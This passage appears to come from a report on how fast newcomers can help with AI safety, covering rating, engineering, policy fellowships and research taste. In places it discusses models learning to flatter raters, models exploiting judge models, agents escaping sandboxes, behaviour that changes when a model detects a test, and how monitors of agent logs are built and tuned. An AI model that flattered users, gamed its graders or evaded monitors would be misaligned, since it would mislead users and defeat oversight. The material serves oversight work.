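- four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The total is 0.837, so the majority is right about 84% of the time.

Now suppose all five learned the same wrong rule and get the same 30 questions out of 100 wrong. The majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one rater, and adding 500 more people with the same training wouldn't help. Partly shared mistakes also limit how much extra raters help. If five raters are each right 70% of the time overall, but all get the same 20 questions wrong and make independent mistakes on the other 80, their majority is right 79% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise that above 80%.

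In this example, a manager who kept the group with the higher kappa would keep the one whose majority vote is wrong more often. The five people with identical mistakes agree completely, so their kappa is 1. Two of the independent raters would agree only 58% of the time, and if half the answers are really unsafe, their kappa is 0.16.

Newcomers who all learn from the same guideline in one week are especially likely to make the same mistakes. Questions with known answers can reveal these mistakes, unless the person who wrote the answers has the same misconception. So a second expert who had no part in writing the guideline should answer some of the questions without seeing the answer key.

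### Flattery, pasted answers and missing knowledge

Raters may share preferences as well as misconceptions. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one praises the user's idea, and raters choose the flattering one 60% of the time. Under the reward model's formula, the flattering answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. Reinforcement learning then magnifies this preference. With a penalty of the kind OpenAI used, full optimisation multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.41/β), where β is the penalty's weight. If β is 0.1, a model that flattered users in half its answers before this training would do so in about 98% afterwards.

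If a new model has learned to flatter its raters, asking those same raters whether it is better won't reveal the problem, because they will probably like the flattery. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that having a model evaluated by the people whose labels trained it shows only that it has learned to please them. A team should have other people do the final check and tell them to judge accuracy separately from tone.

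Some raters have a chatbot do their work. Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, and its spokeswoman told Mint that some had been caught using AI to critique AI. Raters who paste from the same chatbot make the same mistakes, so checking whether they agree won't catch them. Hidden test questions won't catch them either if the chatbot knows the answers. Those questions should include some that current models get wrong, and deadlines should leave raters enough time to do the work themselves.

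Other raters are honest but don't know enough. For *Rubricon* (2026), non-experts judged 367 criteria, including some in finance and physics, that experts had already judged. They matched the experts 64% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28. GPT-5 mini, a small language model, matched them 72.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46. Untrained volunteers may therefore be worse than a small model at judging questions beyond their knowledge. *CLR-voyance* (2026) told its physicians to skip any case they felt unqualified to judge, a rule that is easy to copy provided nobody loses pay for skipping.

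### What AI raters have taken over

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used people to label each step because they saw no simple way to automate the labels. Models now write many of these labels, and people check a sample. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model judged the steps that another model took to search for information and answer questions. The research team judged 50 of these attempts by hand and agreed with 84% of the model's labels. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), people checked 450 automatic labels and corrected 46, or about 10%.

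An ordinary program can replace the rater for anything a rule can check, such as whether code returns the right type of data. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues for using programs this way because a model in training can learn to exploit the weaknesses of another model that judges it.

Checking answers against finished rubrics has also largely moved to AI. The main evaluation in *DRBench Pro* used a language model to judge 2,304 reports at about $0.27 each, while the ten annotators labelled only 12 reports, to test whether AI judges could be trusted. *ClinConsensus* (2026) used physicians' labels to train a small model as a grader. Models can also draft rubrics cheaply. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* puts the cost of a rubric at $29.50 when a clinician writes it and $0.02 when a model does.

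AI labels are weaker where the judgment is less definite. In a second audit of the PRO-Step labels, by a more advanced model, agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for whether a piece of reasoning had added anything useful. For whole pieces of professional work, the automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts, although each comparison took an expert more than an hour.

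Using AI for every label also brings back the problem of shared mistakes, since one model can repeat the same errors across a million labels. Using several different models helps somewhat. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), three models and a clinician graded the same answers. If at least two models disagreed with the clinician about a criterion, she reviewed it, and her second decision was final. Expert time then goes mainly to the doubtful cases.

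For most newcomers, auditing AI labels is probably a better first job than producing labels in bulk. At five minutes a label, five people could check 450 in a day. If they found 10% wrong, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether to use the rest. They would still need a labeling guideline, which may not exist in a crisis. If a new model starts doing something dangerous that nobody has described before, an expert has to define the behavior before people or models can label it.

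## Can engineers from other fields start at once?

A strong software engineer can often do useful safety work in the first week if it doesn't depend on a company's internal systems. For example, someone who has never trained a model can still write a program that reads a model's logs. Engineers usually need months of learning before they can change the training code or the safeguards that protect the public, and there may not be time for that in an emergency.

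### From log readers to training code

The table starts with the work that depends least on internal systems. The entries are judgments about a typical case.

| Work | What the engineer already knows | What they must learn | Access | What a mistake can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone tools and dashboards | Programming, testing, design | The log format and what users want to find out | Sample files | One tool, usually visibly |
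| Data pipelines | Moving and cleaning large datasets | Which records matter, and the privacy rules | A copy of the data, often confidential | Every result based on the data, often silently |
| Test environments | Networks, cloud services, isolating programs | How AI agents misuse tools | A separate cloud account | Test scores, or other people's computers if an agent gets out |
| Ordinary security hardening | Passwords, permissions, software updates, signs of intrusion | Where the model's weights are and who needs them | Network plans, sometimes administrator rights | A service, or a defence that everyone believes is working |
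| Production safeguards | Keeping a large service reliable | How a filter affects harmful and harmless requests | Live systems and user data | Protection or service for every user |
| Training code | Large programs that run on many machines, in some cases | Machine learning, the codebase, signs of a bad run | Code, computing cluster and weights | A training run, or the model's behaviour |

Security hardening doesn't fit this order neatly. It takes little knowledge of AI, since a stolen password works the same way at a bank, but it may require a lot of trust. A crisis team can reduce the trust required by giving a security engineer read-only access to the list of accounts and permissions. She marks the accounts that have more rights than they need, and a staff member removes the excess rights.

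An infrastructure engineer from a bank would also recognise much of the work that large-scale testing requires. UK AISI describes in its engineering guide how it manages and records calls to AI companies' models, controls their cost, and gives researchers machines and data. UK AISI says every team attempting serious evaluation builds much of this from scratch. Deciding how strictly to contain a particular test takes more experience, and UK AISI has senior staff and technical leads decide case by case.

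Production safeguards are harder because an improvement in one place can do damage in another. Suppose a service gets 100 million harmless requests a day, and an engineer makes its filter stricter. The new filter stops more attacks but also blocks another 0.1% of harmless requests, which is 100,000 a day. If the engineer tested it only on attacks, the tests would miss this problem. In training code, a serious mistake may not cause a crash. If somebody accidentally reverses a sign in the reward calculation, the program could run normally and teach the model to give the answers its raters liked least.

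### What outsiders have built

Engineers can start on open-source safety tools without internal access, because anyone can read the code. Inspect, the testing framework, had more than 50 contributors in 2024, according to UK AISI, and more than 240 by June 2026. They included people from AI companies and other government institutes, so we can't tell how many were new to safety. Inspect is useful to experienced teams. Apollo Research tried it for three months and dropped its own framework, partly because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build.

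The evidence is clearer for Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with nearly 15 years' experience who took over part-time as the main maintainer of TransformerLens. Researchers use this library to study what happens inside language models. Meyer recounts in *TransformerLens 2.0* that the project dealt with every waiting code contribution in his first month and merged about 30 of them, from around 20 people. Some had been waiting for quite a while, so the project seems to have lacked a reviewer more than it lacked volunteers. He also split up a disorganised file of almost 3,000 lines without forcing users to change their own code.

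Meyer, who now maintains TransformerLens with Jonah Larson, wasn't a researcher. He interviewed about a dozen users to find out what they needed. But he had already been involved in AI safety for several months, so his case doesn't show that an engineer could do the same on the first day.

Meyer recommended that new contributors start by writing tests for the parts of the library that had none. This is a good first task because a new test doesn't change what the library does, and the person writing it only has to understand the part it covers. Coding assistants can now do some of these starter tasks, and Inspect Evals has written instructions for using them to fix failing tests.

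Petri uses one model, the auditor, to put another through simulated scenarios, and a third to score the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the tool was developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Fellows have months and an experienced mentor, so Petri is weak evidence about what a newcomer could build in a week. Writing scenarios for the auditor is a smaller job. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new ones. A hospital administrator could probably write a more convincing hospital scenario than a programmer could, which matters because a model may behave differently when it can detect a test.

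Open projects can also get more help than they can handle. Inspect Evals stopped taking code for new evaluations in May 2026. According to its *About the Register*, the collection already had over 120 evaluations, checking every submission thoroughly had become impractical, and the evaluations' supporting software could conflict. People now install each new evaluation separately, so updating one can't break another. A crisis team could also keep newcomers' tools separate.

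### How long developers take to settle in

The best measurements of how long engineers take to ramp up come from Microsoft. For *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues studied the code records of eight product groups and surveyed 411 developers who had joined 6 to 13 months earlier. They measured how long new hires took to make a first contribution to the main code, and then to match the typical existing employee. They kept the exact times confidential but say new hires often take weeks or months to make a major contribution.

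New hires first caught up with their colleagues on the number of contributions. They took roughly twice as long to catch up on the number of files changed, which requires a broader understanding of the code. So a newcomer may be able to make frequent small changes long before it is sensible to give them one that affects the whole system.

Developers who joined with more than three years' experience typically took about 20% longer than beginners to make their first contribution, and about 22% longer to catch up in the number of files changed. They may have had harder tasks, and neither measure reflects the quality of their work. Still, a crisis team shouldn't assume that a veteran will learn an unfamiliar codebase faster than a graduate. It also shouldn't judge people by how soon they first contribute, because that was a poor guide to how quickly they caught up afterwards.

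Of the 405 people who answered a question about documentation, 267 said a lack of it had delayed their first contribution. Developers also blamed old code, code that depended on other people's work, and the wait for permissions. Already knowing the programming languages and tools helped, and in most groups so did having a mentor. Some developers suggested attaching permissions to teams instead of individuals, which a company could set up before any crisis.

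Small, clear tasks seem to help too. Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams*, interviewed 32 Microsoft developers who had recently joined a new team and 15 managers, then surveyed 189 other developers and 37 other managers. They cite earlier research in which settling in took over six months, even for some people who moved within a company. In their survey, 88% of the developers agreed that finishing tasks frequently builds a new member's confidence, and 86% said the same about explaining a task's purpose and specifications. The survey recorded opinions about confidence and did not measure output, and only about 12% of the developers and 5% of the managers who received it replied. A typical task at Microsoft took one to four weeks, so a team that needs results within two weeks will have to divide its work into smaller pieces.

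### Do the engineers need to know machine learning?

In 2021, when Anthropic was less than a year old, its employee Andy Jones wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that a shortage of great engineers was limiting the company's safety work. He argued that candidates had to be great software engineers and easy to get on with. Experience with distributed systems and the ability to read machine-learning papers were useful extras. Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) extended the appeal to designers and product managers.

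Jones was writing about whom safety teams should interview, not who could start at once. He also set a demanding test, asking whether a candidate could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library such as PyTorch. Many competent engineers have never worked on anything like that, though Jones thought some could pass with another month or two of effort. He based his list of requirements on people Anthropic had already hired, so we can learn little from it about those Anthropic turned down.

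Later hiring evidence is less encouraging for outsiders. In early 2024, the small safety organisations that yams and colleagues covered wanted people who could run experiments more than they wanted machine-learning engineers. By late 2025, MATS Research had heard that frontier companies mostly fill production safety roles with their own engineers, who already know the systems.

Jones may still have been right that engineering skill matters more than a background in machine learning. But even a skilled engineer has to learn a company's code, and Anthropic had far less of it in 2021. In a crisis, the people who can start soonest on production safeguards will probably be engineers from the company's other teams. Newcomers can help by building the stand-alone tools that those engineers would otherwise have to write.

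### "Help with monitoring"

Suppose the head of a safety team asks three newcomers to "help with monitoring". The company's AI agents write software for its staff. A second model, the monitor, reads the log of each session and scores how suspicious it is, and people review the sessions with the highest scores. A supervisor writes the newcomers three tickets, because otherwise they might spend a week finding out what the team lacks. Each ticket is a short description of a task, with an acceptance test for whether the work is finished. All three tasks use made-up logs, so nobody needs access to real ones.

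One newcomer writes a program to find sessions that the monitor missed. It compares the list of sessions with the list of scores and reports every finished session without a score. An accountant checks payments against invoices similarly. For the acceptance test, the supervisor creates 1,000 sessions and deletes the scores of 30 finished ones. She also leaves five sessions unfinished and gives ten others two scores each, to see whether these cause errors. To pass, the program must list only the 30 sessions whose scores she deleted.

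Another newcomer builds a check that runs whenever someone changes the monitor. It runs the monitor on a fixed set of 50 logs that contain a forbidden action and 950 that don't, and reports how many of each the monitor flags. To test the check, the supervisor replaces the monitor with a fake one whose scores she has chosen in advance. A real model's answers can vary, which is why Inspect Evals also asks its contributors to use fake models in tests. The fake monitor flags 40 of the 50 bad logs and 19 of the 950 harmless ones, so the check must report that it caught 80% of the bad logs and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. When she changes the fake to catch only 35 bad logs, the check must reject the change.

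A monitor with those results might still be unusable. In the test set, 40 of the 59 flagged logs are bad, or 68%. But suppose only one real session in 10,000 is bad. Out of a million sessions, the monitor would catch 80 of the 100 bad ones and also flag about 20,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would find about one bad session in every 250 they read. The supervisor has to choose the score at which the monitor flags a session, because the newcomer doesn't know how many sessions the staff can review or how much harm a missed bad session could do.

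The third newcomer builds a page that shows reviewers each suspicious command and the ten commands before it, and records their decisions. For the acceptance test, a staff member who has never seen the page reviews 20 sessions without help, and all 20 decisions must appear correctly in the saved file. One log contains a small script that would open a pop-up window if the page ran it, and the page fails the test if a window opens. A web security engineer would probably expect this trap, since web pages should treat outside text as untrustworthy, and this text comes from an agent that may be misbehaving.

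Each ticket is perhaps four or five days' work, but waiting for reviews could use up the rest of the two weeks. When Arcadia Impact maintained Inspect Evals, it aimed to respond to a code contribution within three days and to each later revision within 24 hours. At that pace, a newcomer who needed two rounds of corrections could spend five of the ten working days waiting. The supervisor should try to review work the same day, and give the newcomers most of the acceptance tests at the start so they can find simple mistakes themselves. Once the tools pass the tests, a staff engineer connects them to the real logs, and the newcomers can move on to other tickets while they wait for clearance.

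## How quickly can technologists help with policy and in government?

Technologists can help with policy within days if an official asks them a specific question and a colleague who knows the office edits the answer. A policy memo is useful only if an official acts on it, so it can't be tested in advance the way an engineer can test a monitoring tool on made-up logs. Getting a job inside government takes much longer than answering a question. The three main American fellowships that publish their calendars take about eight months to a year from the application deadline to the first day of work. In an emergency, most of the quick help will therefore come from people who already work in government or used to.

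### Four kinds of policy work

Suppose that after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, a legislature wants AI companies to report whenever an agent escapes from a test. The work divides roughly into four tasks, and newcomers would be useful for some much sooner than for others.

Technologists can help soonest by explaining technical subjects. An infrastructure engineer could take a day or two to write two pages on what a sandbox is and how agents can reach the internet through a shared service. Another engineer can check the facts. The most likely problem is that the pages answer a question nobody asked in the office they are written for, and only someone who works there can spot that.

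The law then needs a definition of "escape". If the definition covers every unauthorised attempt to connect to the internet, a company that runs tens of thousands of agents might have to report thousands of attempts that its own filters blocked. If it covers only break-ins at other organisations, the company could stay silent about an agent that got out and happened to do no damage. A technologist will see both problems quickly. But she won't know whether "escape" already has a meaning elsewhere in the law, or what a regulator could prove in court, so she has to draft definitions and technical annexes with a lawyer, which probably takes weeks.

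Commenting on a published proposal is the easiest task for an outsider to start, since it often requires no job, contract or clearance. A useful comment identifies a specific clause, describes a case in which it fails and proposes new wording. The commenter also needs to know which parts of the proposal are still open to change, or they may waste time arguing against something the drafters have already settled.

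Somebody also has to get the measure through the institution by deciding which committee should take it, who must agree before publication, and what to give up in exchange for support. This takes very little technical knowledge. A policy professional from another field may be good at it immediately, and needs an engineer mainly to warn her when a compromise would make the rule useless.

Reading helps much less with steering than with the other tasks. A parliament's formal rules are public, and a newcomer could learn the main steps in a weekend. But she can't look up which adviser the committee chair trusts, or whether an objection is serious or a bargaining position. People seldom write such things down, and the answers change as people come and go. TechCongress, which places technologists in the US Congress, tells applicants in its *Application & Fellowship Resources* that each office operates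 like "its own small business". It doesn't allow remote work, partly because fellows accompany members to hearings and votes. TechCongress has an interest in saying that being there matters, and nobody seems to have compared its fellows with people who only read about Congress. Still, the explanation fits what Collins found among the laser builders.

### How technologists get a desk

TechCongress took applications for its January 2027 class until 25 June 2026. Selection takes eight to ten weeks. Fellows then spend their first three weeks on orientation, which covers legislative procedure, committee jurisdiction, memo writing and oversight letters, along with visits to experts. They spend another three weeks finding an office.

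The TechCongress fellowship has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress since 2015. It aimed to place 20 in 2026 and placed 15. Khan, who runs outreach for TechCongress, says in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that many fellows arrive with no government experience, and compares the fellowship to a master's degree in Congress. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists AI among the subjects of nine of the 15, usually with others such as energy or privacy. If a crisis came tomorrow, those nine would be more useful than any number of new applicants, though each works for only one member or committee.

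The Horizon Fellowship places experts in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists an application deadline of 30 August 2026, most offers by the end of November, part-time remote training from January to March, matching with a host in April and May, and usually a summer start. The training lasts ten weeks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service says in a job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*, that its 2026 class of 35 is its largest yet and that staff capacity is the main obstacle to growing further.

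The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the oldest and largest of these fellowships. Applicants need a doctorate, or a master's degree in engineering plus three years' experience. The State Department's *AAAS Science & Technology* lists an annual deadline of 1 November and a term from 1 September to 31 August. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) counts 148 fellows in the 2025–26 class, 102 of them in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. The number fluctuates in the first months because some fellows are waiting for security clearances.

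The Presidential Innovation Fellows are a smaller and more senior group. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme, placed 17 technology experts at ten agencies in 2026 for a year each. They mostly advise on and build government services, such as AI tools that speed up permits. The Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Work with us* asked agencies to submit requests by 15 December 2023 for fellows in the 2024 AI class, who would start that summer.

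The US Tech Force is the largest recent attempt to hire technologists quickly. The Office of Personnel Management launched it in December 2025 and aimed to hire 1,000 early-career engineers and data specialists, possibly by the end of March, but didn't send agencies the first lists of candidates until March. By May it had hired 180 to 200 people, only ten of whom had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Personnel officers were unsure which hiring rules applied and weren't used to choosing from a central list.

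FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that about 500 members were at work by mid-November, half the goal almost a year after the launch. But around 440 started after June, or nearly 90 a month, so the programme became much faster once agencies had learned how to use it. Most members will write software or work with data rather than draft rules, and many sit in separate teams. The programme is a better model for supplying engineers to a government testing institute than for supplying policy advisers.

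| Programme | Deadline to desk | Training | Term | Latest known class | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | About 8 months | 3 weeks, then 3 to find an office | 10 or 12 months | 15 | January 2027 closed; next applications in summer 2027 |
| Horizon | 9–12 months | 10 weeks, part-time | 6 or 12 months, sometimes renewed | 35 | Choosing fellows for summer 2027 |
| AAAS | About 10½ months | 2 weeks | 12 months, usually renewable | 148 | Annual deadline passed on 1 November |
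| Presidential Innovation Fellows | No published figure | No published figure | 12 months | 17 | 2026 class at work |
| US Tech Force | At least 4 months for the first recruits, counted from launch | Partly from partner companies | 2 years | About 500 | Hiring continuously |

The evidence on what fellows achieve is thin. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. TechCongress says about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third join think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry in policy roles. Both programmes reported these figures themselves, and the figures cover only careers. TechCongress also says that it judges fellows more by what they learn than by what they produce, and that fellows rarely get a law passed.

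Both organisations also report that almost every fellow finds a host, which shows that offices want technical help. But the programmes pay the fellows, so an office only has to think a fellow is worth a desk and some supervision. The Tech Force and the Presidential Innovation Fellows have published job assignments and hiring figures, but no comparable evidence on what happened afterwards.

### From the call to the first memo

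Suppose a crisis breaks on 1 June 2026 and an engineer decides that day to apply to TechCongress. The table follows TechCongress's actual calendar and uses the longer estimate for selection. The last step is a guess at how long she needs in the job before she writes something the office can use with ordinary editing.

| Step | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Applying by the deadline of 25 June | 3.5 |
| Selection | 10 |
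| Waiting for the January start | 17.5 |
| Orientation | 3 |
| Finding an office | 3 |
| Writing a first useful memo | 4 |
| Total | 41 |

Her memo would be ready in mid-March 2027. If the crisis had begun on 1 July, after the deadline, she would have had to apply in 2027 and start in January 2028. The same steps would then have taken about 89 weeks.

Waiting for the fixed January start date takes longer than any other step. Without that wait, and with only one week to apply, the process would still take 21 weeks, well beyond the three months that count as short notice. A crisis programme would also have to shorten selection or do it in advance. Training takes only three of the 41 weeks, so replacing it with a weekend course would save very little time.

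Teaching people who already work in government may be quicker than placing technologists there. McCourt School of Public Policy's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* teaches congressional staff about technology and implementation on Friday evenings. In 2026, applications closed on 6 March and classes started two weeks later, with at most seven sessions of two and a half hours each. That won't prepare a legislative aide to judge an AI evaluation, but it may help her ask an outside engineer a question that can be answered in two pages.

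### Are fellowships fast?

AAAS created a Rapid Response Cohort in AI for Congress, which had six fellows in 2025–26. By September 2025, when applications opened for the following year, AAAS had renamed it the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI and let people apply through the ordinary annual form, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). The cohort therefore now follows the same calendar as other AAAS fellowships.

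Horizon opened an AI Rapid Response Fellowship in the summer of 2026, with placements in the executive branch to begin as soon as possible. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) relayed the call on 3 July, with a deadline of 22 July. Horizon wanted people who could contribute "from day one". It counted private-sector technical work as relevant experience and didn't require time in government, but it encouraged former officials to apply and preferred people who had held a security clearance. The fellowship saves time by choosing people who need less preparation. Horizon has not yet published anything on how soon these fellows started.

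TechCongress tried something similar after the 2023 executive order on AI gave agencies new duties. Its *AI Security Fellowship* sought technologists with at least seven years' experience to help carry out the order. Fellows who passed a background check were to start in August or September 2024, at least nine months after the president signed the order.

Once people get in, fellowships seem to prepare them quickly compared with the alternatives. An engineer with no policy experience can become an adviser to a senator after three weeks of orientation, while a public policy degree takes a year or two. But getting in takes longer, and few people do. The latest TechCongress, Horizon and AAAS classes add up to fewer than 200 people. IAPS, a think tank, comes closer to short notice with a three-month AI policy fellowship that people can do remotely, but in 2026 even that began 17 weeks after its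 application deadline.

### The UK's taskforce

Britain built a technical team inside government much faster than any of these programmes could have supplied one. In April 2023, the government announced £100 million for what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June. He later recalled for UK AISI, the taskforce's successor, that the responsible department had one AI researcher when he arrived.

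The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report on 7 September, after eleven weeks of building its team, and claimed more than 50 years of collective experience in frontier AI. By 30 October, Hogarth (2023) reported that the research team had tripled its capacity and had 150 years of experience. These totals don't show how many people it had hired, since 50 years could mean five people with ten years each or ten people with five. After almost eight months, the renamed AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers, and by the following spring it had over 30.

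By the end of October, the early team had 11 partner organisations, including Apollo Research, and relied on them for expertise it didn't yet have. It demonstrated the main risks at the Bletchley Park summit in early November (techUK, 2024), less than five months after Hogarth arrived. By the eight-month report, it had begun testing advanced models before their release. A demonstration for ministers is easier to produce than a test that a company will trust, which helps explain why the demonstrations came first.

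The taskforce's speed is weak evidence of how fast newcomers to AI safety learn, because it mostly hired people who already knew the subject. One senior recruit, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and another, Rumman Chowdhury, had run an organisation that tested models for social harms. Both were new to government, but according to Computer Weekly, the director came from Downing Street and had worked on Covid strategy. So the researchers didn't each have to learn how Whitehall works before they could start.

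The taskforce also had the prime minister's support, generous funding and a fixed summit date, so a department that copied only its recruitment would probably be slower. The team's structure is easier to copy. A few technical people who know AI well work beside an official who can get them contracts, computers and a meeting with the minister.

### Who wrote the EU's Code of Practice?

The European Union, by contrast, had far more volunteers than it could fit in one meeting. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, and the Code of Practice details how they can meet those duties. This account of the Code is general background without a cited source, so its dates and numbers deserve less trust than those above.

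The European Commission's AI Office organised the work, but 13 independent experts wrote the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered assessing, reducing and governing the most serious risks. The experts included computer scientists and lawyers, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, universities, civil society and organisations of authors and publishers joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024.

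The chairs published a first draft about six weeks later. Participants sent written comments through an online form and joined working-group meetings, and the chairs then rewrote the text. They published three drafts in all before the final version appeared on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after the opening meeting and about two months late.

Volunteers could therefore contribute within weeks, but a small group decided what to do with their contributions. Suppose 400 people each sent five comments. At five minutes a comment, reading all 2,000 would take 167 hours, or a manageable 13 hours or so for each of the 13 experts. Reconciling the comments would be harder, because one commenter may want stricter outside testing while another wants none, and someone has to choose wording that the companies might sign and the Commission can accept. Newcomers could help by sorting the comments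 by clause and grouping those that make the same point. An expert would still need to check the groups, because a sorter who doesn't know the subject could mistake an original objection for a routine one.

Critics attacked the process from several sides. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs while other participants had much less chance to be heard. The developers would have to carry out the measures and knew what their systems could do, so there was a practical reason to consult them separately. But this also gave the companies being regulated more contact with the people drafting the rules, which is very useful in policy work.

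Civil society groups also found the time for comments too short. They had about two weeks for the first draft, which favours organisations with full-time policy staff over an engineer who reads the draft after work. Some companies complained that the Code went further than the Act, and Meta refused to sign it. Having so many participants did not settle any of these disputes. The lesson for a crisis is to name the drafters first, then ask volunteers about specific clauses and give them enough time to answer.

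### What alumni could do

The fellowships that are too slow to bring in newcomers have already trained thousands of people. AAAS alone has more than 4,000 former fellows and runs an alumni network to help them work together. TechCongress describes its alumni as very active, although it mostly offers them events, job openings and contact with one another.

A former fellow who returned to an office that wanted her could skip selection, orientation and perhaps the search for a host. If she needed a week to agree terms and a week to catch up, her first useful memo might take two or three weeks instead of 41. That estimate is a guess and assumes she needs no new clearance, but even three times as long would still count as short notice.

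If 5% of AAAS's alumni know enough about computing or biosecurity to help with an AI emergency, and one in five of those could leave their jobs for a few months, that would be 40 people, more than the whole Horizon class of 2026. The true number could easily be half or double that. The programme dates from 1973, so many alumni have retired, and someone who left Congress eight years ago still knows how a bill moves through it but may no longer have contacts there.

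Alumni's new jobs can also create conflicts of interest. One third of TechCongress fellows go into industry. They may include some of the fellows who know most about AI companies, but an office drafting rules for those companies may not be able to consult them. TechCongress already requires fellows to declare that they have no conflict of interest. An alumni network that kept these declarations up to date, and recorded each member's expertise and former offices, could tell a committee within a day whom it might call. It could also arrange a short meeting each year between alumni and current staff to keep up personal contacts.

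## Why does research judgment mature later than execution skill?

In about three months, a capable newcomer can learn to run safety experiments but probably can't learn to choose them well, because it takes weeks or months to find out whether a choice was good. This ability to choose, called research taste, is like the unwritten knowledge of an office that lets a former congressional fellow write a useful memo quickly. It is also unclear how well experienced researchers choose. When ten of them rated the same proposals, their initial ratings agreed little more often than chance.

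### What taste decides

Suppose an engineer is building a lie detector for a language model. She records the numbers inside the model while it answers questions, then trains a small program to tell true answers from false ones. The program is right on 95% of her test questions, but it also reports a lie whenever the model writes fiction.

Writing the code and calculating the 95% figure take execution skill. She needs research judgment to decide whether a lie detector is worth building, and whether its trouble with fiction is a nuisance she can filter out or a clue that it detects something other than lying. She also needs it to choose what to try next, such as testing the detector on a different model or on one deliberately trained to deceive, and to decide whether to stop if she makes no progress for three weeks.

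Mistakes in these decisions compound. If a project succeeds only when all four are right, someone who gets each one right 90% of the time will succeed in 66% of projects. Someone who gets each one right 70% of the time will succeed in 24%. Connectors, whom MATS's interviewees found so hard to hire from outside, are supposed to be good at the first decision.

### Fast lessons and slow ones

Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, advises newcomers to sort research skills by how quickly they find out whether they did well. The table applies his sorting to twelve weeks of full-time work. The exact waits for feedback are assumptions.

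| Skill | Nanda's range | Assumed wait for feedback | Lessons in 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, running and debugging an experiment | Minutes to hours | 2 hours | 240 |
| Exploring a problem without getting stuck | Days | 2 days | 30 |
| Choosing the next experiment, or when to give up | Weeks | 2 weeks | 6 |
| Coming up with good research ideas | Months | 12 weeks | 1 |

A researcher who gets one lesson every three months gets four a year. Suppose each lesson comes from choosing between two research directions, and she picks the better one 70% of the time. She has a 65% chance of getting at least three of the four right, compared with 31% for someone who tosses a coin. So after a year, neither she nor her supervisor can be at all sure that she has good judgment. In practice they would know even less, because nobody sees how the other direction would have turned out, and a good idea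 can fail because of a bug.

Nanda therefore tells newcomers not to worry about taste at first, and to get their early project ideas from a mentor or a published paper. They should spend at most a month on the basics, which include writing a small language model from scratch and learning the main interpretability techniques, and then move on even though they won't feel ready. For the next two to four weeks they do throwaway projects of one to five days each, such as repeating a published result on a newer model. After that they work in one- or two-week sprints. At the end of each, they review what happened and switch projects unless the current one is going very well.

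His own team has a similar limit. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes letting researchers follow their curiosity for about two weeks before they look for an objective task that can test whether they have found something true and useful. For the lie detector, the task might be to catch lies in conversations the engineer has never seen. If the detector failed, she would have a reason to stop long before a reviewer could give her one.

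On Nanda's schedule, a newcomer starts sprints after six to eight weeks and can complete two to six before the three months are up, which is enough to see a few ideas fail. He warns that novices often become convinced of a direction well before they can recognise a bad one, so their enthusiasm in the second month is poor evidence that the direction is good.

Nanda bases this account on his own experience as a researcher and mentor, and nobody seems to have tested it against another way of training people. But he reports that people entirely new to interpretability often publish at a top conference within a few months of starting MATS with him. This fits his account, since they can run experiments quickly while he checks their choices. He picks them from a pool of applicants, so a typical volunteer would probably take longer.

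### Do experienced researchers agree?

If taste is a skill that researchers acquire, experienced researchers should often prefer the same proposals. The best evidence on this in AI safety comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which Anthropic published in August. The researchers wanted to know whether AI models could take over some of the judging, so they first had to measure how well people did it.

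Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety experiments, three for each of 45 questions. To judge them, they chose ten researchers from MATS and Constellation for their experience in AI safety, which ranged from six months to four years. The field is so young that some people count as experienced after six months, about the length of two ordinary fellowships.

Four of the ten scored each proposal from 1, for a typical idea from a language model, to 5, for one that a full-time safety researcher might pitch, and said how confident they were. Then they split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who hadn't heard the discussion. Giving in to a partner therefore wouldn't raise the measured agreement.

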